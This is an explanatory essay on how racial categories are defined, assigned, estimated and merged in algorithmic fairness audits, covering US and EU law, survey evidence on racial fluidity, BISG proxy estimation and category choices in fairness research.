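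Most fairness formulas are symmetric, which fits anticlassification better. Swap the 0 and the 1 in demographic parity, and the two sides of the equation trade places but the requirement is the same. This is true of equal opportunity as well. An antisubordination rule would have to be lopsided. If A = 1 marks the group of lower status, it might be

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) ≥ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0).

Swapping the labels now makes the rule protect the other group. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which group has the lower status, because a column of names or numbers does not record that.

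Take the lender that approves 56% of group 0 and 44% of group 1.

| Test | If group 1 is Black and group 0 white | If group 1 is white and group 0 Black |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails |
| Anticlassification | Unlawful if the lender decided by race | Unlawful if the lender decided by race |
| Antisubordination | Suspect, because the gap adds to an existing disadvantage | Much less objectionable |

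Demographic parity also doesn't specify how the lender should close the gap. The lender could approve 12 more people in group 1 or reject 12 more in group 0, and the second option helps nobody in group 1.

But parity is far from a perfect fit with anticlassification. A lender that enforces parity by setting a separate cutoff for each race is sorting people by race, which anticlassification forbids. Unawareness, the rule that keeps A out of the model's inputs, is also symmetric and is a closer match.

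Some lawyers have argued that disparate-impact law should be one-sided. In 1981 the US Commission on Civil Rights wrote that the law "cannot sensibly be applied to white males". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejects this view in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), saying that a one-sided rule would be unconstitutional. It relies partly on the *Ames* decision. *Ames* was about intentional discrimination, so it does not strictly settle the point, but the current Supreme Court would probably agree with the Office.

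### Are the groups interchangeable?

Hanna and colleagues regard this symmetry as a defect. They argue that putting races into "a mathematically comparable form", as group fairness does, amounts to denying that the races stand in a hierarchy, and that group fairness then aims for sameness between groups without accounting for how they came to differ. They draw on Black feminist writers who object to treating oppressed groups as interchangeable, and on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that standard ideas of equal opportunity leave out the group hierarchy built into the opportunities.

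Wang makes a related complaint that researchers treat protected attributes as interchangeable. Fairness papers commonly introduce A as "race or gender" and never specify which. She wants researchers to justify using a method developed for one attribute on another, though she does not think every method has to differ by attribute.

Her clearest evidence comes from tests of language models. One widely used benchmark was built by taking 16 stereotypes from the research literature and applying each to every group on a list. "Women should not be in the STEM fields" is a stereotype, but the same template also produced "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which is close to the opposite of the usual stereotype. A model's rejection of the second sentence is weak evidence about whether it is prejudiced against Asians. Another benchmark has over 450,000 prompts, produced largely by combining 26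 templates with about 600 demographic groups.

Wang also supports her argument with studies of hate speech, in which detectors built for hatred of a particular group performed better than generic ones. One study found that the kind of identity under attack, such as religion or sex, affected the language more than whether the group was dominant or marginalized. Abstraction therefore has a drawback, because a generic detector would miss more abuse.

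She also cites a comparison of 19 methods for making models robust to changes in their data, in which the results varied by attribute. This is weaker evidence because the results also varied by dataset. If a method works for race in one dataset but fails for sex in another, the difference may be due to the dataset.

Equal treatment can be the right goal for one attribute and the wrong goal for another. Wang imagines a chatbot that teaches algebra. It should probably give boys and girls the same help, and its designers could test this by changing the student's sex and checking that the answers stay the same. For race, she cites research suggesting that word problems fitted to students' culture and language can help them learn, so requiring the chatbot to give everyone the same problems could do harm. A critic might answer that the chatbot should respond to a student's language and interests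 directly, without guessing them from race.

Wang acknowledges that abstraction has advantages. Companies often measure whatever is easy to measure, so they may check for discrimination against disabled people only because they can reuse a tool built for race. Sociologists have long borrowed in this way. In 1951 Helen Hacker proposed studying women as a "minority group" so that researchers could use theories developed for Black and Jewish Americans. The same subtraction measures differences in pay or loan approvals between any groups, and Wang gives wages as a case where one measure can serve many groups. Her evidence is strongest against using the same test for what people say about different groups.

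Symmetric formulas also spare the auditor from ranking groups by disadvantage, which can be hard. Asian Americans, for example, have higher average incomes than white Americans but have also faced exclusion and violence. A symmetric measure does not require a symmetric response. An auditor who finds a 12-point gap knows which group is behind and can take history into account when deciding how to respond.

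Another defense of abstraction is that the law protects everyone alike. Given *Ames*, this is a good defense of swapping Black and white, but not of swapping race and age. Wang describes an evaluation of language models that covered ages 20 to 100 and compared people over 60 with those under 60, although the age discrimination law protects people only from age 40. When a government agency uses race in a decision, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling reason and a narrow means. For sex, they require only an important reason and a substantial connection to it. A public university might therefore successfully defend a correction to its model for sex but lose in court over the same correction for race.

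### The Supreme Court's objection to racial categories

Critics beyond the left also find the official categories crude. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, partly because the universities' racial categories were "imprecise in many ways". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "Asian" was too broad, because the universities did not seem to care whether they had enough South Asians so long as they had enough East Asians. He called "Hispanic" arbitrary or undefined. The categories also had no clear place for Middle Eastern applicants, and North Carolina's lawyer could not say how the university classified someone from Iraq or Egypt.

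These flaws mattered because the universities had to show a close connection between their method and their goal of a diverse student body. Roberts suggested that the categories worked against that goal. A university trying to raise its Hispanic share would apparently prefer a class with 15% of its students from Mexico to one with 10% from several Latin American countries, though the second might well be more diverse. The Court had other grounds, including that admissions are zero-sum, so favoring some races meant disfavoring others, and that the programs had no clear end point.

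Two concurring justices went further. Neil Gorsuch traced the boxes to federal officials in the 1970s who wanted a way to collect data. Clarence Thomas, who has opposed affirmative action for decades, called races "ephemeral, socially constructed categories" and saw this as a reason for the government to stop sorting people by race. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that "deeming race irrelevant in law does not make it so in life." Hanna and colleagues also treat race as socially constructed, but they take this as a reason to learn the history of the categories and to choose a measure of race that suits the harm under study.

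Whether a crude category is good enough depends on its use, so the history of the categories cannot settle the argument by itself. "Asian" is a poor guide to what a student will add to a seminar. But if a landlord turns away everyone who looks Asian to him, the category describes fairly well whom he rejects. The Court's point about imprecision is therefore stronger against using race to pursue diversity than against using it to detect discrimination.

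The Court still allows universities to consider an applicant's own account of how race has affected his or her life, if that account is tied to a quality such as courage or determination. Hanna and colleagues also want context beyond a person's recorded race, but they mean how institutions such as the police work, which an applicant's essay may not reveal.

### Using race to correct a model in the United States

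Since 2025 the federal government has reduced companies' incentive to look for racial gaps and given them more reason to worry about closing those gaps. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to avoid disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. In a passage that the Justice Department quotes, the order criticizes "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.

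Agencies in several fields have followed it. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money in December 2025, and the consumer credit regulator did the same for lending in April 2026. The Transportation Department rescinded part of its civil rights rules in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission said it would no longer enforce disparate impact (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026), arguing that the doctrine effectively makes companies decide by race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact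 For Discrimination Cases*).

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission may soon rescind the decades-old guidelines that many employers use to test their own hiring for unintended discrimination. By October it had sent the White House a proposal to do so, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But private and state-law claims survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), so an employer that stops checking its model could still lose a lawsuit. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former leaders of the Commission have called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers.

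Suppose an employer checks its screening model and finds that it selects too few Black applicants. The employer could lower the passing score for Black applicants alone, but this is almost certainly illegal because Congress banned separate cutoffs by race on employment tests in 1991. It could also collect better data on Black workers, if the model had learned from too few of them, or train several models and choose the one with the smallest racial gap among those that predict equally well.

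The law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many of the milder changes are not discrimination at all, so the employer does not need to justify them as affirmative action. Her main reason is that no single correct model exists before anyone considers race. Building a model involves many choices, and equally accurate models can disagree about particular people. A white applicant who would have passed under one of these models was never entitled to have the employer use it. Kim accepts that some corrections are probably illegal, and that giving a model access to race when it makes predictions is often legally uncertain.

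The Office of Legal Counsel is much stricter, holding that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, picking the model with the smallest gap could be illegal, even though the model does not use race as an input. Yet the same opinion says that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity can be evidence of discrimination. An employer might reasonably wonder how to adopt such an alternative without doing so because of race. Fixing poor data seems safest, since the employer can defend it on accuracy alone. Kim wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions*, and the courts have not yet settled how much of her argument still holds after that decision.

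### Sensitive data in the European Union

European developers first need legal permission to hold the labels. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from processing data about race, religion, health or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. A company that wants to test its hiring model for racial bias may therefore lack the race labels it needs. The EU's 2024 AI Act created a narrow exception for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring.

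*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, replacing an earlier provision with a broader one, *Article 4a*. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data exceptionally, where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Providers must have safeguards, and they may not use sensitive data if other data, including synthetic data, would be sufficient.

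The amendment was a compromise between two aims of EU law, privacy and equal treatment. In January the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the "strictly necessary" condition and define the scope clearly, as National Law Review reported. The digital-rights group EDRi still thinks the new law weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data (*AI Omnibus analysis*, 2026). The same law postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so many providers are allowed to look for bias before they are required to.

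EU equality law determines whether a company that is permitted to hold data on a protected attribute may also treat groups differently. It still prohibits indirect discrimination (roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact) and allows only limited positive action. Privacy rules also differ by attribute. Sex is not on the list of specially protected data, so a company can compare men and women under the ordinary rules. A company may be permitted to use data on race but have none, because many European governments do not record it.

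## How a person is assigned a label

An organization with a list of categories still has to assign each person to one. People may describe themselves in their own words or tick a box on a form. An observer may decide by looking at them, a clerk may copy the entry from an older record, or a computer may estimate the category from a name and address. These methods often give different labels for the same person, and datasets rarely record which method was used.

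### Several measures called "race"

The sociologist Wendy Roth argues that "race" covers several things that researchers can measure separately, each suited to different questions. Hanna and colleagues adapted her scheme for fairness research.

| Dimension | Usual way to measure it | Outcomes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity: how people see themselves | Open question with no preset options | Voting, political mobilization, social networks, choice of where to live |
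| Racial self-classification: the box people tick | Question with fixed options | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race, from appearance | An interviewer decides at first sight | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, from interaction | An interviewer decides after a conversation | Discrimination at work, in housing or over accent |
| Reflected race: what people think others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify |
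| Phenotype: skin color, hair, facial features | Interviewer ratings or physical measurement | Discrimination, income gaps, criminal justice, health care |

A man with Dominican parents might call himself Dominican in answer to an open question, tick "Hispanic" on a form and look Black to a police officer. A researcher studying whether police stop Black drivers more often needs the officer's impression of each driver's race. If she used the form instead, she would count this man's stops in the wrong group. Hanna and colleagues warn that this kind of mismatch can hide part of a disparity.

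Roth's scheme is easier to apply to decisions by people than to decisions by models. A loan officer who meets an applicant can respond to her skin color or accent, but the imaginary lender's model uses only income, debts and similar data. Other people's impressions may have affected those data, for example if employers paid the applicant less because of how they saw her. An auditor could therefore defend using either observed race or self-classification, and might get different results from each. Hanna and colleagues point out that observed race and phenotype become nearly the same when software analyzes photographs, because the software has only the image.

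### Answers on forms

Even people's own answers depend on how someone asks the question. The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth has followed 12,686 Americans who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979, and it identified Hispanic participants in three ways. In 1978 survey staff used the family's stated origins, or a Spanish surname together with Spanish spoken in a parent's childhood home. In 1979 participants chose from a card with 28 origins, and in 2002 they answered yes or no to whether they were Hispanic. In *Still Searching for a True Race?*, Saperstein and Penner (2016) report that only 32% of 1,437 people counted as Hispanic by the first method were Hispanic by all three. Many participants had left the survey by 2002, which may partly explain the low figure.

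Among about 1,400 participants who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979, those who had been unemployed for a long time or had received welfare were more likely to identify as Hispanic in 2002. When successful people stop identifying with a group, the average outcome for those who still do gets worse. A lender that relied on self-reports might therefore find a larger gap in repayment between Hispanic and other applicants than if it used ancestry.

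### Observers and official records

The best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness, over COMPAS, depends on race labels, and it is not known how they were assigned. Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists who investigated COMPAS, told Hanna and colleagues in 2019 that he did not know how the Broward sheriff's office had classified people by race. Some police forces ask the person, while others copy state records or rely on an officer's impression. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, used the same data in its rebuttal, as did the outside researchers who reanalyzed the case.

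Uncertainty about defendants' race labels probably does not overturn ProPublica's main finding. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk, a gap of about 21 points. If one in ten people in each group had belonged to the other, and the errors were random, the true gap would have been about 27 points, because mixing two groups makes them look more alike. Errors related to a person's criminal history could have widened or narrowed the gap. The labels of Hispanic defendants are the most doubtful, because a Hispanic person can also be Black or white and the office recorded only one value.

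If deputies judged by appearance, their labels would be a reasonable choice for studying how police and courts treat people, but a worse one for comparing Broward's jail population with the census, which mostly uses people's own answers.

Death certificates are a clearer example of errors in official records. A funeral director usually fills in the race of the person who died, ideally after asking the family. *The Validity of Race and Hispanic-origin Reporting on Death Certificates in the United States* (Arias et al., 2016) compared certificates with the answers the same people had given to surveys while alive. The certificates misclassified about 40% of American Indians and Alaska Natives, but only about 3% of Hispanic and Asian people. Death rates for American Indians and Alaska Natives will therefore look too low unless statisticians correct for the errors.

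In datasets of faces, the observer may be a stranger who sees only a photograph. Paid online workers judged the race of each face in FairFace, a dataset for testing face-analysis software. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Zaid Khan and Yun Fu (2021) tested whether similar racial categories mean the same thing in different face datasets. They trained a separate classifier on each of four datasets to learn how that dataset's labels separate the races, then compared how the classifiers labeled the same faces.

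The classifiers disagreed often enough for Khan and Fu to conclude that each dataset had its own racial system, even though the datasets used the same category names. Some categories were consistently less stable than others, and the classifiers tended to leave ethnic groups out of a category when their members did not look like its stereotype. Some of the disagreement may be due to the photographs, because a classifier can also learn differences in lighting or image quality. But a company that tests its software on "Asian" faces from one dataset cannot assume it would get the same error rate on "Asian" faces from another.

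### Whether labels change with a person's circumstances

*Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) uses the youth survey to test whether a person's label changes over time. In nearly every round from 1979 to 1998, the interviewer recorded the participant as "black", "white" or "other". Interviewers chose the label at the end of the interview, after hearing about the person's income, job and marriage, and had no instructions on how to decide. From one round to the next, 6% of the labels changed.

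About 20% of participants had at least one change in the race that interviewers recorded. A third of these 2,588 people had a single label that differed from the rest, but 30% had five or more. Interviewers also recorded participants' sex, and that record changed for only about 0.3% of people from one round to the next. Careless recording is therefore unlikely to explain most of the changes in race.

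The changes were related to events in people's lives. Interviewers were more likely to label people as black after they had been unemployed, and the people themselves were more likely to identify as black. Marriage was associated with a shift toward white in both kinds of label. The sociologist Lisa Wade reports that of the participants who identified as white in 1979 and then went to prison, 81% still identified as white in 2002, a much lower share than among those who had not been to prison. This comparison is imperfect because the 1979 card had no "white" option, so Saperstein and Penner counted people as white if they chose a European origin such as Irish or French.

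Saperstein and Penner argue that these changes help preserve racial inequality. If people who do well become white and people who do badly become black, white people as a group will still look more successful, even when individuals rise and fall.

Rory Kramer, Robert DeFina and Lance Hannon replied in 2016 that random recording errors could produce the same pattern. For example, a survey might cover 9,000 white people, 10% of whom are unemployed, and 1,000 Black people, 20% of whom are unemployed. Nobody's race changes, but in the first round interviewers put 1% of people in the wrong group. They record 1,080 people as Black, including 90 who are white.

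In the second round the interviewers make no mistakes, so these 90 people appear to become white. Among everyone first recorded as Black, this happens to 9.3% of those with jobs (81 of 873) and 4.3% of those without (9 of 207). The difference comes only from correcting the interviewers' errors, but it looks as though having a job makes people more likely to become white.

Kramer and his co-authors tested this idea on the real survey. According to Saperstein and Penner, Kramer's team gave everyone the same race in 1979 as in 2002, then switched 1.6% of the 1979 answers at random to match the share of participants who had changed between black and not black in the real data. After repeating this 100 times, they concluded that random errors could explain the 2012 results.

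Saperstein and Penner objected that errors would affect the later answers as well as the earlier ones. They divided the same number of random switches between the two years, ran 1,000 simulations, and did something similar for the interviewers' labels. Their results for long-term unemployment are below, in log odds. A positive number means that unemployed people were more likely to have that label.

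| Label | Link with unemployment in the real data | Average link from random errors alone | Simulations with a link at least as strong as the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person identifies as black | 0.76 | 0.37 | 2% |
| Person identifies as white | −0.41 | −0.28 | 4% |
| Interviewer records black | 0.32 | 0.33 | 54% |
| Interviewer records white | −0.29 | −0.26 | 2% |

The reply works well for people's own answers, since random errors rarely produced links as strong as the real ones. It works much less well for interviewers' classifications. Random errors alone matched the real link with being recorded as black in more than half of the simulations, and they could account for most of the link with being recorded as white.

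A stricter test compares each person only with themselves at other times, which removes the influence of any fixed "true" race. Here, going to prison was no longer significantly linked, in the statistical sense, to how interviewers classified people, though it still made people less likely to identify as white. Unemployment still had a small link to being recorded as black. Hannon and DeFina separately argued that an earlier finding about prison by Saperstein and Penner was fragile. Saperstein and Penner replied that their results did not depend on how they had coded the data.

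A 2011 experiment by Saperstein, Penner, the psychologist Jonathan Freeman and others provides better evidence that status affects perception. Participants classified faces by race, and the same faces appeared with either a business suit or a janitor's coveralls. The clothes changed some of the answers. Even when participants chose "white" for a face shown with coveralls, they moved the computer mouse closer to the "black" box on the way. Errors in old survey records cannot explain this result, though a quick judgment about an unfamiliar face differs from an interviewer's judgment after a long conversation.

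Hispanic participants were a minority of the survey but about two-thirds of the people whose labels changed. Of those who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979, 87% had at least one inconsistent label from interviewers, compared with 8% of everyone else. The interviewers had no "Hispanic" option, so they had to choose among three boxes that fitted many of these people badly. In a second critique, Richard Alba and two co-authors concluded that non-Hispanic white and Black people "exhibit very little fluidity" (quoted by the Russell Sage Foundation).

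The census gives similar results on a much larger scale. *America's Churning Races* (Liebler et al., 2017) linked the 2000 and 2010 census answers of 162 million people and found that 6.1% reported a different race or Hispanic origin in 2010. Among non-Hispanic white people 3% did so, and among non-Hispanic Black people 6%. Changes were much more common among Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and people who had reported several races. The Bureau did not ask these people why their answers differed, and in some households a different person may have filled in the form.

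Labels were probably less stable when census-takers chose them and "mulatto" was an option. In *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error*, Gullickson mentions his work with Saperstein on linked censuses from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They found that many people's labels changed between "black" and "mulatto" from one census to the next, and that for Southern men these changes were related to changes in their occupational status.

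Changes like these are a bigger problem for an audit that includes many Hispanic or Native American people than for one that compares only Black and white applicants. The risk is greatest in criminal justice, where an arrest or prison term might influence both a person's label and the outcome a model predicts.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Many organizations that want to check for discrimination have no racial labels. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask about race except for mortgages. Regulators and companies often fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that health researchers developed in the 2000s. It starts with the racial makeup of everyone who has a given surname, which the Census Bureau publishes for common names, and then adjusts for where the person lives:

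P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. The sum runs over all groups r′, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. Her census tract contains 0.02% of all Black people and 0.01% of all white people.

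- Black: 0.6 × 0.0002 = 0.00012
- White: 0.4 × 0.0001 = 0.00004

The total is 0.00016, so the probability that she is Black is 0.00012 ÷ 0.00016 = 0.75, and the probability that she is white is 0.25. Her address raises the probability that she is Black because a Black American is twice as likely as a white American to live there. With these numbers, the area would still have more white residents than Black ones, because the United States has several times as many white people as Black people.

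The method assumes that among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This is often false, because relatives with the same surname often live near one another. A newer version adds first names and assumes that they are also unrelated to surname and address within each race. If the applicant's first name were twice as common among white people as among Black people, her estimate would become 0.6 Black and 0.4 white.

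The simpler way for an auditor to use these probabilities is to give each person the most likely label, so the applicant counts as Black. The auditor can instead count her as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a white one. This weighting avoids putting anyone in a single category, but it tends to make groups look more alike. Suppose a lender approves her and rejects a man whose probabilities are the reverse, 0.25 Black and 0.75 white. The weighted approval rates are 75% for Black applicants and 25% for white ones. If she is in fact Black and he is white, the true rates are 100% and 0%.

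In 2013 federal regulators ordered the lender Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers over discriminatory pricing of car loans, in a case that relied on estimated race. Republican staff in the House of Representatives later called the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's approach "junk science". Federal regulators have since turned away from disparate impact, but insurers could use estimated race to test their models under a draft rule in Colorado and guidance in New York.

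### How estimated race distorts an audit

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the errors in estimated race labels in North Carolina, where the public voter register includes names and self-reported race. They estimated the race of 1.85 million voters from their first names, surnames and areas, and gave each voter the most likely label. The method labeled 91% of white voters as white, but it labeled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white.

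They then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when race came from people's own answers, and $3.42 higher when it came from the estimated labels.

Errors in the labels affected this gap in two opposite ways. First, they mixed people of different races under the same label. About 22% of the voters whom the method labeled Black were white, and about 11% of those it labeled white were Black. If every voter paid the average premium for their true race, those labeled Black would pay $2.08 more than the true white average and those labeled white would pay $0.37 more, so the gap would shrink to $1.71. Xin and colleagues prove that this kind of shrinkage always occurs if equal numbers of people are mislabeled in each direction between any two groups.

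The second effect was geographic and strong enough to reverse the first. The method uses addresses, so it tends to label Black voters correctly if they live in heavily Black areas and as white if they live in white areas. Premiums were higher in the heavily Black ZIP codes, so the group labeled Black included too many people from high-premium areas, which made the gap look larger than it was. After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with estimated race ($2.27) than with people's own answers ($1.74).

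The North Carolina data probably exaggerate the geographic effect. Real premiums also depend on a driver's record, credit and car, but Xin and colleagues held these constant, so premiums could vary only with age, sex and ZIP code. Other studies have also found errors in both directions. Some analyses of mortgages found that using estimated race overstated disparities, while a 2024 study of loan approvals that judged race from photographs found that it understated them. Nathan Kallus and colleagues showed in 2022 that, without further assumptions, an auditor with only estimates of race can usually calculate a range for a disparity but not a single figure.

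### Labels that arrive late

An organization may also collect people's races but not have them in time for an audit. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied the records of 5.3 million adult patients from more than 1,000 US primary care practices. The practices sent dated updates to a central registry, which showed when each patient's race first appeared. It appeared late for 73% of patients, and at least 60 days late for more than half of all patients.

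To measure the effect of late labels, they repeated an audit of care in the first three months of 2018, each time using only the labels available by a given date. Immediately after the quarter ended, the registry had a race for 59% of the 1.8 million patients in the audit. Patients whose labels arrived late were older and less healthy on average, so leaving them out made most conditions and treatments look rarer than they were. For example, the early figure for the share of Hispanic patients who had a common diabetes test was 5.6 percentage points too low.

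Nationally, the early figures were too low for nearly every group, so errors in the gaps between groups were mostly small. Local errors could be much larger. In Arkansas, an early audit would have found almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the difference turned out to be more than 5 points. Within individual practices, about 13% of the early estimates for a racial group were wrong by more than 10 points.

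Gosciak and colleagues also tried filling in missing labels with race estimated from names and addresses. On average, this brought each group's rates closer to their final values. But it significantly reduced errors in the differences between groups for only three of the six health measures, partly because it overstated the rates for several minority groups. The results also leave out about 900,000 patients who would still have no label after three years, because their race never appeared or the researchers' software could not interpret their answer.

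### How LinkedIn estimates race without storing it

Estimated labels also raise a privacy problem, because a company that stores guesses about its users' races could leak or misuse them. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system LinkedIn uses to avoid storing such guesses. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race in a voluntary survey. For the rest, LinkedIn calculates the probability of each race from surname and location, and it never gives anyone a single label.

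Two teams at the company share the work of an audit, which has five main steps. The first team has the probabilities for each member's race, and the second has the results of the model under test, such as how well it ranked job candidates.

1. The first team replaces about 5% of the survey answers with random wrong ones. It also lowers the highest probabilities slightly, so that nobody can pick out the people who answered the survey.
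2. Each team encrypts its list of members with its own secret key, and then each encrypts the other's list too. A member's code is the same whichever key comes first, so the teams can match their records without seeing any names.
3. The second team encrypts its test results in a way that still allows addition. The first team weights them by the racial probabilities and adds them up without being able to read them.
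4. The second team decrypts only the totals for each racial group and calculates the group averages.
5. The teams delete the individual data and the keys.

Osoba and colleagues report tests of two LinkedIn systems. One ranked members, and the test found no significant sign that it placed Black, Hispanic and Native American members, taken together, lower than they deserved. The other recommended items to members, and the quality of its recommendations did not differ significantly among six racial groups.

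These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they might seem. Many members have names and addresses that fit several groups, and they count partly toward each one, which pulls the groups' averages together and can hide a real gap. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The intervals are also too narrow, because they leave out the uncertainty in the estimates of members' race.

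The people in the tests may not be typical of LinkedIn's users either. The system leaves out everyone outside the United States, because the census tables do not apply to them, and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws. Osoba and colleagues think these exclusions are the most likely reason that all six groups scored below 80% of the average for the full set of users in the test of recommendations. The encryption protects members' privacy but does not make the estimates of their race more accurate.

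## How researchers choose categories, and how the choice changes the result

Even when every label in a dataset is accurate, researchers have to decide which labels to keep, merge or drop. A hospital may record thirty ethnic groups, while a researcher studying its patients compares only "white" and "non-white". These decisions can determine whether a model passes a fairness test, and researchers rarely explain them.

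### What 60 fairness papers did

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers that concerned fairness or bias and mentioned race. They came from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness in computing. Of these papers, 24 did not turn race into categories, and another 12 used abstract categories, such as a "group A" that could be any group. The remaining 24 named specific categories, using 14 different schemes among them.

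| Categories | Papers (some used more than one scheme) |
|---|---|
| Black and white | 11 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| White and non-white | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The eight papers that used more than two racial categories had nine different lists between them. All nine included Black and white, seven included Hispanic and five included Asian. No paper used the exact list from the US census.

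Four papers changed their category schemes partway through, and only one gave a reason. One of the other three reported some results for seven categories, some for five and some for two. The list of five omitted "Asian" and "Hispanic", and readers could not tell whether the paper had counted those people as "Other" or left them out of the analysis.

These counts cover one conference in its early years, and Abdu did all the coding herself. FAccT has since published several critiques of how its own researchers use race, so practice there may have improved.

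### The reasons researchers gave

Only 9 of the 24 papers gave any reason for their categories. Some researchers used the data they had. One team kept race and ethnicity in a single field because the Los Angeles City Attorney's office stored them that way. Another team had no data on race, so it used the first yes-or-no variable in its dataset as a stand-in. Such a stand-in may be enough to check that an algorithm runs, but it doesn't measure racial fairness.

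Other reasons were technical. Some fairness algorithms accept only two groups, so a team comparing several of them coded the privileged group as 1 and everyone else as 0, which erases the distinction between, for example, Black and Asian applicants. Another team considered only the percentages of white and Black residents in each community, because checking more attributes would have taken too much computing time. A third team merged small groups to make its statistics more robust.

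Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, report that most fairness research still divides protected attributes into separate groups, often because this suits the algorithm. Researchers do this even to age, which has no natural groups, and to the percentage of a neighborhood's residents who belong to one race. Their alternative method finds the pattern in the data that best predicts the protected attribute, removes it, and repeats this on what is left, which avoids arbitrary cutoffs for ages and neighborhoods. It helps less with an individual's race, which isn't a quantity.

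Abdu and colleagues want researchers to explain in every paper why their categories suit the setting they study. They accept that different settings may need different categories, so 14 schemes would be less of a problem if readers knew the reasons for them.

### Do fairness researchers make racial categories?

Abdu and colleagues go further and call fairness research "an emerging race-making institution". They draw on the sociologist Hana Brown, who argues that rules of evidence, record-keeping and incentives shape how government offices classify people by race. They think journals, conferences, auditors and regulators will increasingly set these rules and incentives for fairness research. They warn that a company could choose a racial classification scheme that makes its system appear fair.

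Their own counts support this claim only in part. Researchers mostly chose from names the government had already made familiar, though they did not copy the census. The variety of schemes also suggests that the field has no settled rules. A category in a conference paper affects few people unless others adopt it, whereas a census category can affect how a state draws its voting districts.

One team in the sample did follow earlier work, though. It used skin color in place of race and cited previous computer vision research as its reason. If a regulator or the makers of auditing software followed earlier work in the same way, a choice that one team made for convenience could become a standard. The claim seems more convincing as a warning than as a description of the field in 2020.

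A newer count suggests that most machine learning researchers never have to decide which racial categories to use. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 254 papers focused on race, 55% of them at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers. Of 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race.

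The figure for safety papers partly reflects how Silva and Oduro defined their classes. They put each paper in exactly one class and treated discrimination as a topic in ethics. A paper may also analyze race without mentioning it in the abstract. But the concentration at three conferences means a fairly small community makes most of the decisions about racial categories.

### How merging groups can hide a gap

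In the loan example, equal opportunity held because the lender approved 80% of repayers in both groups. But group 1 might combine two smaller groups, such as Chinese and Hmong Americans under the label "Asian".

| | Would repay | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Group 1, first subgroup | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Group 1, second subgroup | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Group 1, merged | 40 | 32 | 80% |

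The lender turns away six of the ten repayers in the second subgroup. The test misses this because the merged rate is an average weighted by the size of each subgroup:

(30/40 × 93%) + (10/40 × 40%) = 80%

The merged rate therefore depends on who applies. If the lender used the same model in a town where each subgroup had 20 repayers, and still approved them at the same rates, the merged rate would fall to about 67% and the model would now fail the test.

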